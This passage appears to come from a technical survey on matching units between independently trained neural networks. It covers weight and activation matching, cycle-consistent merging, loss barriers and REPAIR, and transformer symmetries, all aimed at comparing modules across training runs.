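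In the example, the second unit in each hidden layer receives no signal, so it is always silent, and run B's output depends only on a silent unit. The matching with the highest score pairs run A's working units with run B's silent ones, whereas activation matching would pair the working units with each other. Two runs trained on the same task are unlikely to differ this much, but the example shows that a higher weight score does not prove that the correspondence is better.

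### How far restarts disagree

Crisostomi, Fumero and colleagues (2024), in *C²M³*, measured how much the random layer order matters for real networks. For each of three pairs of networks, they ran the algorithm of Ainsworth and colleagues with nine random seeds, averaged the two matched networks, and recorded the averaged network's accuracy. On test images, the best and worst seeds differed by 6 to 7 percentage points. The largest gap, from 62% to 71%, was on the training images of one pair.

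These figures don't reveal how many units changed partners. For a comparison of modules, that number is more useful than accuracy, and it is easy to compute. If P and Q are two matchings of the same layer of N units, the share of units with the same partner in both is

tr(PᵀQ) / N

where tr adds up the diagonal entries. For two random matchings it averages 1/N. A reasonable report gives this share for each layer, averaged over all pairs of, say, ten restarts, along with the range of final scores. It should also say whether the highest-scoring matchings agree with one another. If two matchings have nearly the same score and disagree on half the units, there is no good reason to prefer either.

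Some disagreements between restarts don't affect modules. If unit 12 of run A is paired with unit 40 of run B in one restart and with unit 71 in another, and units 40 and 71 belong to the same module, unit 12 receives the same module label both times. This often happens with near-duplicate units. The researcher should therefore repeat the whole comparison of modules for each matching and report the spread of the results. The researcher should set aside units that keep changing modules, but not those that change only partners.

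Crisostomi and colleagues also avoid the random order by updating every layer at once. They allow permutations with fractional entries, as in the shipping problem, and use the Frank–Wolfe algorithm. At each step, the algorithm computes the table Sₗ for every layer, solves all the assignment problems, and moves part of the way from the current matrices towards the solutions, by the amount that raises the total score most.

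In the example above, this method also gets stuck if it starts from the original order. If it instead starts with every entry at ½, the score is 2.25. The best assignment under the tables then keeps the first layer and swaps the second, and the best step goes 62.5% of the way there, raising the score to about 2.64. From that point, the best assignment swaps both layers, and a full step raises the score to 3.5. The fractional matrices let the method get past the point where the layer-by-layer algorithm stopped.

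On real networks, the starting point made less difference, and its effect was inconsistent. Crisostomi and colleagues tried three starting points on three pairs of ResNet20 networks and measured the loss barrier, the largest rise in loss along the straight line between the two matched networks.

| Pair | Original order | All entries equal | Random start, mean of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
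| b and c | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| a and c | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

With a fixed start, the method returns the same matching every time. Crisostomi and colleagues count this zero variance as an advantage, which it is for merging. But it makes it harder to judge how far to trust a match, because a method that always stops at the same local optimum looks perfectly reliable. Running the method from random starts shows how much the matching can vary.

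### Learning the permutation by gradient descent

A third approach of Ainsworth and colleagues searches directly for the permutation that gives the averaged network the lowest loss. Gradient descent can't adjust a permutation in small steps, so they use a device called a straight-through estimator. They keep a free set of weights, which need not be a reordering of run B at all, and at each training step they

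- find the reordering of run B closest to the free weights, using the layer-by-layer algorithm;
- average this reordered network with run A and compute the loss on some training data;
- apply the resulting gradient to the free weights, as if the first step had not happened.

If the free weights start as a copy of run A, the first reordering is the ordinary weight matching, and training then adjusts that reordering using the data. This method gave the best averaged networks of the paper's three methods, though its lead over the other two was fairly small. It is slow because every training step includes a complete matching. At 3 seconds per matching, the matchings alone would take 50 minutes over a thousand steps.

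Other researchers replace the permutation with a smooth approximation to it. The usual tool is the Sinkhorn operator, for which *SPD* (2026), a paper on ranking search results, gives a compact definition. Take a table of scores M, compute exp(M/τ) for every entry, and then alternately rescale the rows and the columns so that each sums to 1. The temperature τ controls how sharp the result is. For the scores

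| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | 1.5 |
| a₂ | 0 | 1 |

the better assignment pairs a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂, for a total of 2 against 1.5. At τ = 1 the Sinkhorn operator gives these two pairs a weight of only 0.56 each. At τ = 0.1 the weight is 0.92, and at τ = 0.01 it is practically 1. A high temperature provides smooth gradients but an indecisive matching. A low one comes close to a permutation, but the gradients nearly vanish. A final linear assignment then turns the approximation into an exact permutation.

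*Re-basin via implicit Sinkhorn differentiation* (2022) applies this to matching networks, which lets the researcher optimise any differentiable objective, such as distance between weights or loss along the path between the networks. Ordinary differentiation can use too much memory because it has to store every round of rescaling. In one image task in *A Unified Framework for Implicit Sinkhorn Differentiation* (2022), it ran out of memory at 200 rounds, while computing the gradient from the final result alone still worked at 1,000. *Learning Permutation from Structure Without Supervision* (2026) describes a variant called Gumbel–Sinkhorn, which adds random noise to the scores to produce a sample of different permutations. Such a sample could serve the same purpose as restarts, but its spread depends on how much noise the researcher adds.

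### Weights or activations for comparing modules

Most of these methods were built for merging two networks into one. In experiments by Ainsworth and colleagues, weight matching and activation matching worked about equally well for merging, and weight matching was much faster. Comparing modules depends instead on whether each unit's partner has the same role.

A permutation learned from the merged network's loss is the least suitable. In *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026) look for permutations that minimize interference between the two networks. Ideally, each network's weights would give zero when applied to the other's activations, so the merged network could carry out both computations side by side. They merged a network trained on handwritten digits with one trained on pictures of clothing, which weight matching struggles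 to do. Such a merge doesn't depend on paired units being similar, so a permutation can be very good for merging without showing which units correspond.

Matching units by the same quantity used to find the modules risks circularity. Filan and colleagues, for example, find modules in a graph whose edges are the sizes of the weights, so heavy connections hold the modules together. Weight matching tries to align the heavy connections of one run with those of the other. If run A has one very heavy connection, between unit 1 in one layer and unit 1 in the next, and run B has one between units 3 and 2 of the same layers, weight matching will tend to line them up whatever the units do, and the modules around them will seem to agree. Activation matching carries a similar risk if the modules come from correlations between activations. If units a₁ and a₂ in run A respond like b₁ and b₂ in run B, then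 a₁ and a₂ are about as correlated with each other as b₁ and b₂ are.

Matching is therefore safer when it uses the kind of evidence that did not define the modules, which means activations for weight-based modules and weights for activation-based ones. In both cases, the null comparison should repeat the matching step so that it includes the same amount of agreement forced by matching.

Apart from circularity, activations are usually a better basis for matching than weights. The assignment can be solved exactly for each layer on its own, and each pair has a correlation that measures how well it matches. The weight score is less informative about individual units because large weights dominate it, and weight matching mainly aligns the strongest directions (the leading singular vectors) of each matrix. The score also changes when ReLU units are rescaled, so both runs must be normalised first.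 Weights are preferable when no representative data are available. They can also separate two units that respond alike but send their output to different units, and a division into modules may depend on that distinction.

Running both weight matching and activation matching takes little compute. Units that have the same partner under both are a natural core for the comparison, and the size of this core is worth reporting.

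### Why pairwise matchings need not fit together

Showing that a module recurs takes more than two runs. With three runs, A, B and C, matching each pair separately may give results that contradict one another. As an example, we can use three networks, each with two inputs and one hidden layer of two units. Their outgoing weights are all equal, so only the incoming weights affect the matching.

| | Run A | Run B | Run C |
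|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 2) | (−1, 2) |
| Unit 2 | (−1, 0) | (−2, −2) | (1, −2) |

Between runs A and B, keeping the order of the units scores 4 and swapping them scores −4. The scores between B and C are the same, so matching A to C through B pairs unit 1 with unit 1. But between A and C directly, keeping the order scores −2 and swapping scores 2, so unit 1 of run A is paired with unit 2 of run C. All three direct matchings are optimal for their own pairs of runs. They conflict because similarity isn't transitive. B resembles both A and C, but A and C don't resemble each other. If the two units of run C belong to different modules, the label that unit 1 of run A receives depends on whether A is matched to C directly or through B.

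Crisostomi and colleagues tested this on trained networks with the algorithm of Ainsworth and colleagues. They reordered the units of network A to match B, then C, and then the original A. Consistent matchings would have returned the original network exactly, but the result was a distance of about 41 from it. Starting from B or C gave almost the same distance. The reordered network still computed the same function, but a high-loss region separated its weights from those of the original.

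Even with two runs, matching A to B can give different pairs from matching B to A. The objective is symmetric, since reversing the direction only transposes each permutation matrix, so any disagreement must come from the search or from a tie. Such disagreement is another sign that the matching is uncertain.

### One shared order for all runs

The method of Crisostomi and colleagues, called C²M³ for cycle-consistent multi-model merging, gives every run a permutation into a shared order, which they call the universe. It doesn't match any pair of runs directly. If Pᴬ maps from the shared order to run A, and Pᴮ from the shared order to run B, the matching from B to A is

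Pᴬ(Pᴮ)ᵀ

which goes from B into the shared order and then out to A. Going round any cycle gives the identity, because the factors cancel:

Pᴬ(Pᶜ)ᵀ · Pᶜ(Pᴮ)ᵀ · Pᴮ(Pᴬ)ᵀ = I

The objective is the sum of the inner products of the runs' weights over all layers and all pairs of runs, after every run has been put into the shared order. In the small example, the best consistent solution keeps every network in its original order and scores 4 + 4 − 2 = 6. The three separate matchings score 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 but contradict each other. The whole difference comes from the pair A and C, whose score falls from 2 to −2 when the matchings have to be consistent.

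C²M³ finds the permutations with the same Frank–Wolfe procedure as for two networks. It starts with the units in their original orders, then repeatedly computes a gradient for every layer of every run, solves the assignment problems, and takes a partial step, until the total score stops rising. Crisostomi and colleagues prove that the procedure approaches a stationary point, which may not be the best solution. With three ResNet20 networks, it took between 33 seconds and 12 minutes, depending on their width.

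There are simpler ways to get a consistent set. One is to choose one run as the reference and match all the others to it. But when Crisostomi and colleagues merged five networks this way, the result depended heavily on the choice of reference, and with one of them the accuracy fell to 65%. C²M³ did about as well as the best reference. MergeMany, from Ainsworth and colleagues, matches one network at a time to the average of all the others until nothing changes. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) objects that the average of networks that haven't yet been matched may perform very poorly, which would make it a poor target. It suggests merging the networks in pairs, then merging the merged networks, and so on. All of these procedures put the units of every run into a common order, so the matchings they imply between runs can't contradict one another.

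The next table gives the test accuracy in percent after merging five networks trained from different random weights. EMNIST is a dataset of handwritten characters. REPAIR is a correction that restores the mean and variance of each unit's activations after averaging.

| Network and data | MergeMany | C²M³ | MergeMany with REPAIR | C²M³ with REPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, EMNIST | 86 | 87 | 86 | 87 |
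| ResNet, EMNIST | 3 | 27 | 3 | 60 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 37 | 40 | 50 | 69 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 11 | 57 | 62 |

C²M³ is ahead in every row, but without REPAIR its lead is large only for the ResNet on EMNIST. Accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of a match, as the VGG16 figures show. With the same permutations, the merged network scores 11% without REPAIR, barely above guessing, and 62% with it, although REPAIR does not change which units are paired. The cosine similarity between the networks' weights is more direct evidence, and for five ResNet20 networks it was about three times higher in the shared order than before. According to *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026), a doctoral thesis that returns to the method, the main advantage of the shared order is that no single network acts as the anchor. A study of recurring modules also needs an order without an anchor, because the anchor's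 modules would have a special status.

A joint matching can also worsen the matching of pairs that would have matched well separately, because the shared order has to accommodate the worst pair. Crisostomi and colleagues used C²M³ to merge three publicly available ResNet50 networks trained on ImageNet, and with REPAIR the merged network reached only 7% accuracy, against 30% for MergeMany. They attribute the failure to one pair that merged badly while the other two merged well, possibly because the networks had been trained with different recipes. Runs that differ only in their random seed should match more evenly, but one odd run could still weaken the evidence for a module that all the others share.

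The separate pairwise matchings are therefore worth computing first, even if the final comparison uses a shared order. We can then follow each unit of run A to its partner in B, from there to C and back to A, and count the units that return to themselves. In C²M³ every unit returns by construction, so its perfect consistency is not evidence of a good match. When the matchings are computed separately, units can fail to return, and if few units in a layer return, that layer's module labels can't safely be carried from run to run.

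## Checking a match by averaging the two networks

After matching, a researcher can put run B's units in run A's order and average the two networks weight by weight. The average should work about as well as either run if the paired units do the same job, and badly if they do different jobs, because their weights then partly cancel. Papers on matching usually use this check because it is quick and gives a single number. But some averages fail even though a good matching exists, and others succeed even though the paired units have little to do with each other.

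The number is the *loss barrier*. Let θ_A be all the weights of run A, θ_B those of run B in their new order, and L the loss. The straight line between the two networks consists of the points θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B, with λ between 0 and 1. Ainsworth and colleagues define the barrier as

max L(θ(λ)) − ½[L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)]

where the maximum runs over λ. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, subtract a weighted average of the two losses instead:

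max { L(θ(λ)) − [(1 − λ)L(θ_A) + λL(θ_B)] }

Suppose two networks have learned to output the absolute value of a number x. Run A computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is exactly right. Run B has the same two units in the opposite order and slightly larger output weights, so it computes 1.2 ReLU(−x) + 1.2 ReLU(x). On the inputs 1 and −1, the mean squared error is 0 for run A and 0.04 for run B. Without matching, the incoming weights 1 and −1 average to 0, so the averaged network always outputs 0 and its loss is 1. Both formulas give a barrier of 0.98.

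After the two units of run B are swapped, the averaged network computes 1.1 times the size of x, and its loss is 0.01. The second formula now gives a barrier of 0. The first gives 0.02 because it includes run B's higher loss in the barrier. The difference between the formulas is small when the two runs have nearly equal losses, as Ainsworth and colleagues assume. Many papers measure the barrier only at the halfway point, where the loss is usually highest. The result can then be negative, as it is here (0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01), because the averaged network's loss is lower than the mean loss of the two runs.

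### Which networks average well

When the barrier is about zero, the two networks are *linearly mode connected*. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that in sufficiently wide networks, most solutions found by ordinary training can be permuted so that no barrier remains between any two of them. Their search for such permutations nearly removed the barrier between very wide fully connected networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but left large barriers in networks of more than a few layers.

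Ainsworth and colleagues tested the conjecture with the matching methods of the previous section. On MNIST, all three methods reduced the barrier between fully connected networks to zero, and with two of them the averaged network had a lower test loss than either original network. On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, matching reduced the barrier between fully connected networks about tenfold but did not remove it. Ainsworth and colleagues suggest that these networks were too small for the harder images.

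The barrier that remained after matching depended strongly on network width. On CIFAR-10, two ResNet20 networks of standard width still had a clear barrier, while much wider ones had none, the first such result for independently trained ResNets. The barrier for VGG-16 also shrank with width, although the widest version did not fit into the available memory. Ainsworth and colleagues suggest that the search may have missed a good permutation for the narrow networks, or that narrow networks may differ by something other than a permutation.

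Training time mattered too. Matching did not remove the barrier between networks at the start of training, and connectivity appeared only gradually.

Several things besides the units two runs share affect the barrier, so these results do not reliably measure how many units are shared. They do not establish that wide and fully trained networks share nearly all their units while other networks share fewer.

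### Why averages of deep networks go silent

Jordan and colleagues found that the activations of units in averaged networks varied less across images with each successive layer. In an average of two 35-layer networks, the last layers gave almost the same output for every image. In VGG and ResNet50 networks, the variance had fallen more than tenfold by the final layers. A network in this state can't distinguish its inputs, even if the neurons were matched well.

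The cause is simple arithmetic. In the first layer, before the nonlinearity, a unit of the halfway network computes the mean of its two parents, X₁ and X₂. If both have the same variance and their correlation is ρ, then

Var((X₁ + X₂)/2) = ½(1 + ρ) · Var(X₁)

Averaging two perfectly matched units would keep all the variance, but Jordan and colleagues report that matched units typically have a correlation of about 0.4, which leaves only 70%. The calculation does not apply exactly to deeper layers, but if each layer lost 30% of the remaining variance, only 8% would be left after seven layers.

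Their correction, REPAIR, sets each unit's mean and standard deviation to the averages of its parents' values. In the example, this multiplies the unit's standard deviation by 1/√0.7, or about 1.2. REPAIR reduced the barrier from 76 to 20 percentage points of accuracy for two ResNet50 networks trained on ImageNet, and left a barrier of only 1.5 points for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The merging results in the previous section also include this correction.

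REPAIR does not change the pairing, so most of the ResNet50 barrier came from averaging imperfectly correlated units, and its height of 76 points did not prove that the matching had failed. But a correlation of 0.4 means that a linear prediction from one unit explains only 16% of its partner's variance. Evidently, a repaired average can perform well even when the paired units are only loosely correlated.

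### Permutations that the search misses

A large barrier can also mean that a good permutation exists but the algorithm did not find it. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, give the clearest evidence of this. They first separate three claims that earlier work had conflated.

- *Weak* connectivity means that for every pair of networks, some permutation removes the barrier. A third network may need a different one.
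- *Strong* connectivity means that each network has a single permutation, chosen once, and that no barrier remains between any two of the permuted networks.
- *Simultaneous* weak connectivity concerns two sequences of networks, such as the saved stages of two training runs. One permutation must remove the barrier between the two networks at every stage.

The experiment on simultaneous connectivity used VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Sharma and colleagues matched two runs at the end of training and applied that permutation to all the earlier stages. Fully trained networks had an error barrier of around 70 percentage points without matching. With the permutation from the end, the barrier was between 3 and 8 points at every stage. But when they ran weight matching separately at each stage, it failed to align the networks before about epoch 80. The early networks could be matched all along,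 so at least in this setting, the missing connectivity was a failure of the search. (The very first stages are weak evidence, since an untrained network is guessing and its average with another can hardly do worse.)

Weight matching fails early in training because it depends on large weights, most of which appear later. Sharma and colleagues found that deleting the smallest weights before matching left the result as good as before, while deleting weights at random made it worse. Lower layers could be matched earlier in training than higher ones, and activation matching generally worked better than weight matching in difficult cases. To compare modules at different stages of training, it is therefore safer to match the finished networks and apply the resulting permutation to the earlier checkpoints.

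The same advice applies to pruning, which matters here because Filan and colleagues pruned 90% of the weights before looking for modules. Sharma and colleagues pruned networks in rounds, each time removing the smallest 20% of the remaining weights, resetting the rest to earlier values and retraining. When they matched two of these sparse networks directly, the barriers were higher than when they reused the permutation found before pruning.

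They also pruned one run to find its *mask*, the list of connections that survive pruning. They then reordered a second run to match the first and applied the mask to it. After retraining, the second run reached its full accuracy with as little as 7% of its weights. The same mask worked less well without the reordering. This shows that much of the pattern of important connections carries over between runs, which is closer to a claim about modules than any result about the barrier. It does not prove that every pair of units is right, because retraining lets a network partly adapt to a poor mask.

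Comparing many runs requires strong connectivity, because the neurons of every run must be put into one shared order. To test for it, Sharma and colleagues matched networks A and B separately to a third network, C, and measured the barrier between A and B. The barrier fell as the networks became wider, but it stayed well above the barrier left after matching A and B directly. They conjecture that strong connectivity holds for sufficiently wide networks, but the experiments so far support only the weak form with any confidence.

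No experiment of this kind can show that a good permutation doesn't exist. Ainsworth and colleagues point out that there are so many possible permutations that the conjecture is practically impossible to disprove for networks of realistic width.

### What a low barrier reveals about the units

*Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (Ito, Yamada and Kumagai, 2024) measured the distance between the two networks' weights and found that matching lowers the barrier without making the weights nearly equal. The next table compares weight matching with a search that directly minimises the loss of the averaged network. It gives the barrier at the halfway point and the percentage by which each method reduced the distance between the weights. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing.

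| Network and images | Barrier, weight matching | Distance reduced by | Barrier, loss-based search | Distance reduced by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 0.035 | 6.6% | 0.060 | 0% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.167 | 7.0% | 0.119 | 0% |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | −0.183 | 17.9% | −0.342 | 3% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | −0.033 | 20.3% | −0.037 | 9% |

If the two sets of weights start out roughly at right angles and have equal length, a 7% reduction in distance corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.14 after matching, and a 20% reduction to about 0.36, so the weights are far from equal even in the best case. Ito and colleagues also used the slope and curvature of the loss around each network to predict the barrier, which should work if the networks are close together. For ResNet20, they predicted a barrier of 7.5, about 45 times the actual one.

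They explain the low barriers by splitting each weight matrix into simple parts:

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how much of the incoming signal lies along a direction vᵢ, multiplies that amount by a strength sᵢ (the singular value), and sends it out along a direction uᵢ. A direction is a pattern across all the units of a layer. The strengths were almost the same across ten runs, so the runs differed mainly in their directions.

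Weight matching brings the directions of the two networks' strongest parts closer together and has less effect on the weaker ones. This is enough to make the average work, because the signals reaching a hidden layer lie mostly along its strongest directions. The alignment was still only partial, as the strongest parts of the two VGG11 or ResNet20 networks scored about 0.2 at most on a scale where 1 means that all the directions agree. Activation matching gave very similar results.

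Aligning the strong directions does not determine every unit's match. Changing the match of a unit that contributes heavily to them would spoil the alignment, but two units that contribute little can swap matches with almost no harm to the averaged network, even if they belong to different modules. This suggests that a low barrier is better evidence for the matches of the most influential units than for the rest, though this inference goes beyond what Ito and colleagues measured.

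The loss-based search casts more doubt on the usual reading. It gives barriers about as low as weight matching does, yet for VGG11 and ResNet20 the weights are no closer than before, and the alignment score for the strongest parts is below 0.04. The search found a permutation that makes the average work, but these measurements detect no alignment between the two networks. A researcher who chooses the permutation by the loss of the average therefore can't use that loss to check the match.

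A better check uses a third network. Ito and colleagues matched two networks to it and then measured the barrier between those two, which neither search was designed to reduce. This barrier was smaller with weight matching than with the loss-based search, as expected if only weight matching had found a real correspondence.

### Averages that work without any matching

Matching may be unnecessary in very wide networks. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, averaged independently trained networks without reordering their units. The table gives the accuracy lost at the halfway point, in percentage points.

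| Network, width and images | No matching | Weight matching |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 16 times wider, MNIST | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Fully connected, 16 times wider, Fashion-MNIST | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11, 16 times wider, CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20, 32 times wider, CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 5.1 |

These are means of three merges whose results varied widely, so they do not establish that matching does harm. But the losses in the first column are small, and the merged networks also kept high accuracy when Ito and colleagues shuffled the units first.

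The explanation is that the two computations run almost independently inside the average. Let W_A and W_B be the next layer's weights in the two runs, and z_A and z_B the activations entering that layer. After the first layer, the averaged network holds roughly ½(z_A + z_B), and multiplying this by the averaged weights gives

¼(W_A z_A + W_B z_B + W_A z_B + W_B z_A)

The first two terms are what each run would compute alone. The last two are interference from one run's weights acting on the other run's activations. In very wide networks the interference is close to zero, because each run uses only a small part of the space and the two parts hardly overlap. The ReLU then acts on the two signals almost separately, since few units are strongly active in both. The averaged network's activations at layer ℓ are therefore about (z_A + z_B)/2^ℓ, where z_A and z_B are the two runs' activations at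 that layer. Its final scores rank the classes in nearly the same order as the sum of the two runs' scores.

The scores shrink by half at every layer, which makes the averaged network's confidence far too low, so its loss is high even though its accuracy is also high. To get a barrier near zero, Ito and colleagues had to multiply the scores by a constant, which they estimated on a fifth of the test images before measuring the loss on the rest.

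The earlier example shows how little such an average depends on the pairing. Suppose both runs have four hidden units and compute the size of x. Run A uses only units 1 and 2, and run B uses only units 3 and 4, so every working unit is paired with a silent one. Yet the averaged network outputs exactly half the size of x, and doubling its output gives the correct answer.

The effect also depends on weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small and confines each run to fewer directions. It appeared when the penalty was fairly strong, but VGG-11 and ResNet-20 had large barriers again when the penalty was 30 times weaker. All the experiments used small images and simple classifiers, so the result may not extend to larger models.

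The formal version of the 2021 conjecture implies that any two solutions have no barrier between them even in their original order, provided that reordering a solution always yields another solution. Under this version, each network A has one permutation P that removes the barrier between it and every other solution. Applying P to another solution B yields a solution too, so P applied to A has no barrier with P applied to B. Undoing P in both networks does not change the loss along the path between them, so A and B have no barrier either. Sharma and colleagues note that people often misquote the formal statement as the much milder weak form.

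In networks of ordinary width, the permutations that Ito and colleagues chose to reduce interference can produce a more accurate averaged network than weight matching does. Two VGG-11 networks trained on CIFAR-10 had a mean accuracy of 86.7%. Averaging their weights gave a network with 60.9% accuracy without a permutation, 80.4% with weight matching, and 87.1% with a permutation chosen to reduce interference. A researcher who picked the permutation with the most accurate averaged network would therefore pick one that was not meant to pair similar units.

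The simplest safeguard is to also measure the barrier for random permutations. If it is low too, the test can't distinguish a good matching from a bad one. Even at moderate width, the barriers may differ only slightly. When Ito and colleagues averaged fully connected MNIST networks with 512 units per layer, the averaged network reached 93.4% accuracy without any permutation and 97.6% with weight matching, the same as the original networks.

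A more informative test is to feed run B's reordered activations into run A's next layer and compute

‖W_A z_B‖ / ‖W_A z_A‖

averaged over many inputs. The 2025 paper uses this ratio to measure interference. If the units match well, W_A z_B should be about as large as W_A z_A and should point in nearly the same direction. A ratio close to zero means that the two computations are running side by side, so the low barrier is no evidence that the units correspond.

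### Checking the units directly

For a comparison of modules, the researcher needs to know how many individual pairs are right and which ones. The most direct approach is to plant a known answer, as in the earlier test with a shuffled copy of run A. To make that test harder, the researcher can replace each standardised activation z in the copy by

0.4z + 0.92ε

where ε is independent random noise of the same variance. Each unit then has a correlation of about 0.4 with its true partner, the typical value that Jordan and colleagues report.

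Near-duplicate units are hard to match. Suppose two units have a correlation of 0.95 with each other in run A. Each then has a correlation of 0.4 with its true partner and 0.38 with the wrong one. If the activations are roughly bell-shaped, a matching based on 100 independent inputs will swap the two about one time in six. With 1,000 inputs, it will swap them about one time in a thousand. The test can therefore show whether the input set is large enough, though independent noise interferes less with matching than the systematic differences between real runs do.

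A more realistic version trains one network for a while, makes two copies, and finishes training them on the same data in different orders. Sharma and colleagues, who used such sibling networks for another purpose, found that VGG-16 siblings separated after about five epochs ended up with no barrier between them in their original order, so most units had probably kept their positions. The researcher can shuffle one sibling, match it to the other, and count how many units return to their places. Matching is harder when the siblings separate earlier and harder still for fully independent runs, so the share recovered is probably an upper limit for independent runs.

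The correct matching between independently trained networks is usually unknown. Bürgin and colleagues trained an exception, networks in which some weights were frozen at the same constants in every run. If the constants are large enough, the correct matching keeps the neurons in their original order. Bürgin and colleagues compared the total correlation of the best matching with that of the original order and of random orders. As the constants grew, the total correlation of the original order came close to that of the best matching, while that of random orders stayed clearly lower. Such networks could be used to test matching methods. However, large fixed weights also restrict what a network can learn, so a method that works on these networks may not work on ordinary ones.

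Correlations on fresh inputs guard against pairs that correlate by chance in activation matching, and they can also check pairs matched by weights. The full list of correlations is more useful than a layer's average, because a few excellent pairs can hide many poor ones in the average. For each unit, it helps to record the correlation with its partner, with a randomly chosen unit, and with the best alternative in the same layer. A pair with a correlation of 0.40 is much less certain if the best alternative is at 0.38 than if it is at 0.10.

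Correlation shows whether two units respond together, but not how the rest of each network uses their output. To test that, the researcher can hold each unit in a matched pair at its average activation and compare how much the loss rises for each class of image. For example, if holding a unit in run A at its average raises the loss by 0.30 on cats, 0.25 on dogs and 0.01 on trucks, a partner in run B with increases of 0.28, 0.22 and 0.02 probably has the same role. A partner that affects the loss only on trucks does not have the same role, even if the two units' activations are correlated. Here too, agreement should be clearly higher between partners than between random pairs.

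Near-duplicates can spoil this test as well. If run A has one unit for wheels and run B has two, removing run A's unit may do a lot of damage, while removing either of run B's matching units does almost none because the other still responds to wheels. Removing near-duplicates together avoids this problem. Once the researcher has found modules in both runs, it is also worth removing a whole module from each and comparing the damage, since this depends less on how many copies of a unit each run contains.

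## Matching transformers and mixture-of-experts models

GPT-2 is a transformer, the design used by nearly all current language models. The earlier comparisons of GPT-2 runs covered only the hidden units of the feed-forward layers, because a transformer also contains long lists of numbers that have no individual counterparts in another run, however well the two runs agree.

For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the *residual stream*. Every layer adds to this stream in two steps. In the attention step, several *heads* copy information between tokens in parallel. In the feed-forward step, a small network with one hidden layer, the MLP, processes each token separately. GPT2-small has 768 numbers in its stream, and each of its 12 layers has 12 heads and 3,072 hidden units. The table shows which changes leave each part's function intact.

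| Part | Changes that preserve the function | One-to-one matching |
|---|---|---|
| MLP hidden units | Reordering, and in some designs rescaling | Yes |
| Attention heads | Reordering | Yes, as whole heads |
| Channels inside a head | Any invertible mixing, with a compensating change | No |
| Residual-stream coordinates | Any rotation or reflection shared by all layers, and an overall rescaling | No |

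### Hidden units and heads

As in other networks, reordering the hidden units of a transformer's MLP doesn't change its function. GPT-2's units use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Doubling the input of a GELU doesn't double its output, so rescaling one of these units would change the function. Many newer models use gated MLPs, in which each hidden unit multiplies a gate φ(x·g) by a value x·u, where x is the input and g and u are two sets of incoming weights. Li and Shen (2026) point out in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* that multiplying u by any nonzero number and dividing the unit's outgoing weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged. That number can be negative, so two equivalent units can have activations of opposite sign. Activation matching should therefore use absolute correlations.

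An attention head computes a score for every pair of tokens. If x and y are the two tokens' normalised streams, written as rows, the score is x W_Q W_Kᵀ yᵀ, divided by a constant. The query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K enter only through their product, so for any invertible matrix M the scores stay the same under

W_Q → W_Q M,  W_K → W_K (M⁻¹)ᵀ

*Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (Maurya, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of how averaging the weights of two heads that compute the same scores can change those scores. Suppose one head has matrices W_Q and W_K and the other has 3W_Q and W_K/3. Averaging their weights gives 2W_Q and ⅔W_K, so the averaged head's scores are 4/3 of the correct ones.

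The value matrix W_V and the output matrix W_O, which determine what a head copies, have the same freedom. A single channel inside a head therefore has no identity of its own, and it makes no sense to ask which channel of another run it matches. Whole heads can still be compared through the products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O, which don't depend on the choice of M. (Many models use rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of query and key channels by an angle that depends on the token's position. M then has to respect these pairs, but the values and outputs keep their full freedom.)

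### Why the residual stream is different

Suppose the stream has two coordinates, (3, 4), and an MLP unit has incoming weights (2, 1), so its sum is 10. A rotation can turn the stream into (5, 0) and the weights into (2, −1), and the sum is still 10. This also holds after normalisation. The simplest form, RMSNorm, divides the stream by the root mean square of its coordinates, which is the same for (3, 4) and (5, 0). If the same rotation is applied to every matrix that takes input from the stream or adds to it, the network computes the same function as before, even though the second coordinate has changed from 4 to 0.

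GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates and multiplies each one by a learned factor. Both operations depend on the choice of coordinates, but the neighbouring weight matrices can absorb them exactly. This leaves RMSNorm, so the coordinates can again be rotated freely.

The same rotation doesn't work on MLP hidden units because the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately. For example, two ReLU units with incoming sums (−4, 3) output (0, 3). If a rotation turns the sums into (0, 5), the units output (0, 5), but applying that rotation to the original outputs gives (2.4, 1.8). No fixed change to the outgoing weights can correct this mismatch on every input.

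A matching can translate a module of MLP units from one run to another, unit by unit. This doesn't work for a module of residual-stream coordinates, because a rotation can spread one coordinate over all the others without changing what the network does. Researchers comparing structure in the stream should therefore compare subspaces, meaning sets of directions, rather than lists of coordinates.

A graph of MLP units can also leave out the residual stream's coordinates. The edge between a unit in one MLP and a unit in a later one is then the inner product of the first unit's outgoing weights and the second unit's incoming weights. Rotating the stream changes both weight vectors but not their inner product. Rescaling the whole stream multiplies every edge by the same factor, which doesn't affect the n-cut. The graph is incomplete, though, because it misses every connection that runs through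 attention.

### Aligning two small transformers

Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, sort these changes into four classes:

- *permutations*, which apply to units with a nonlinearity such as GELU;
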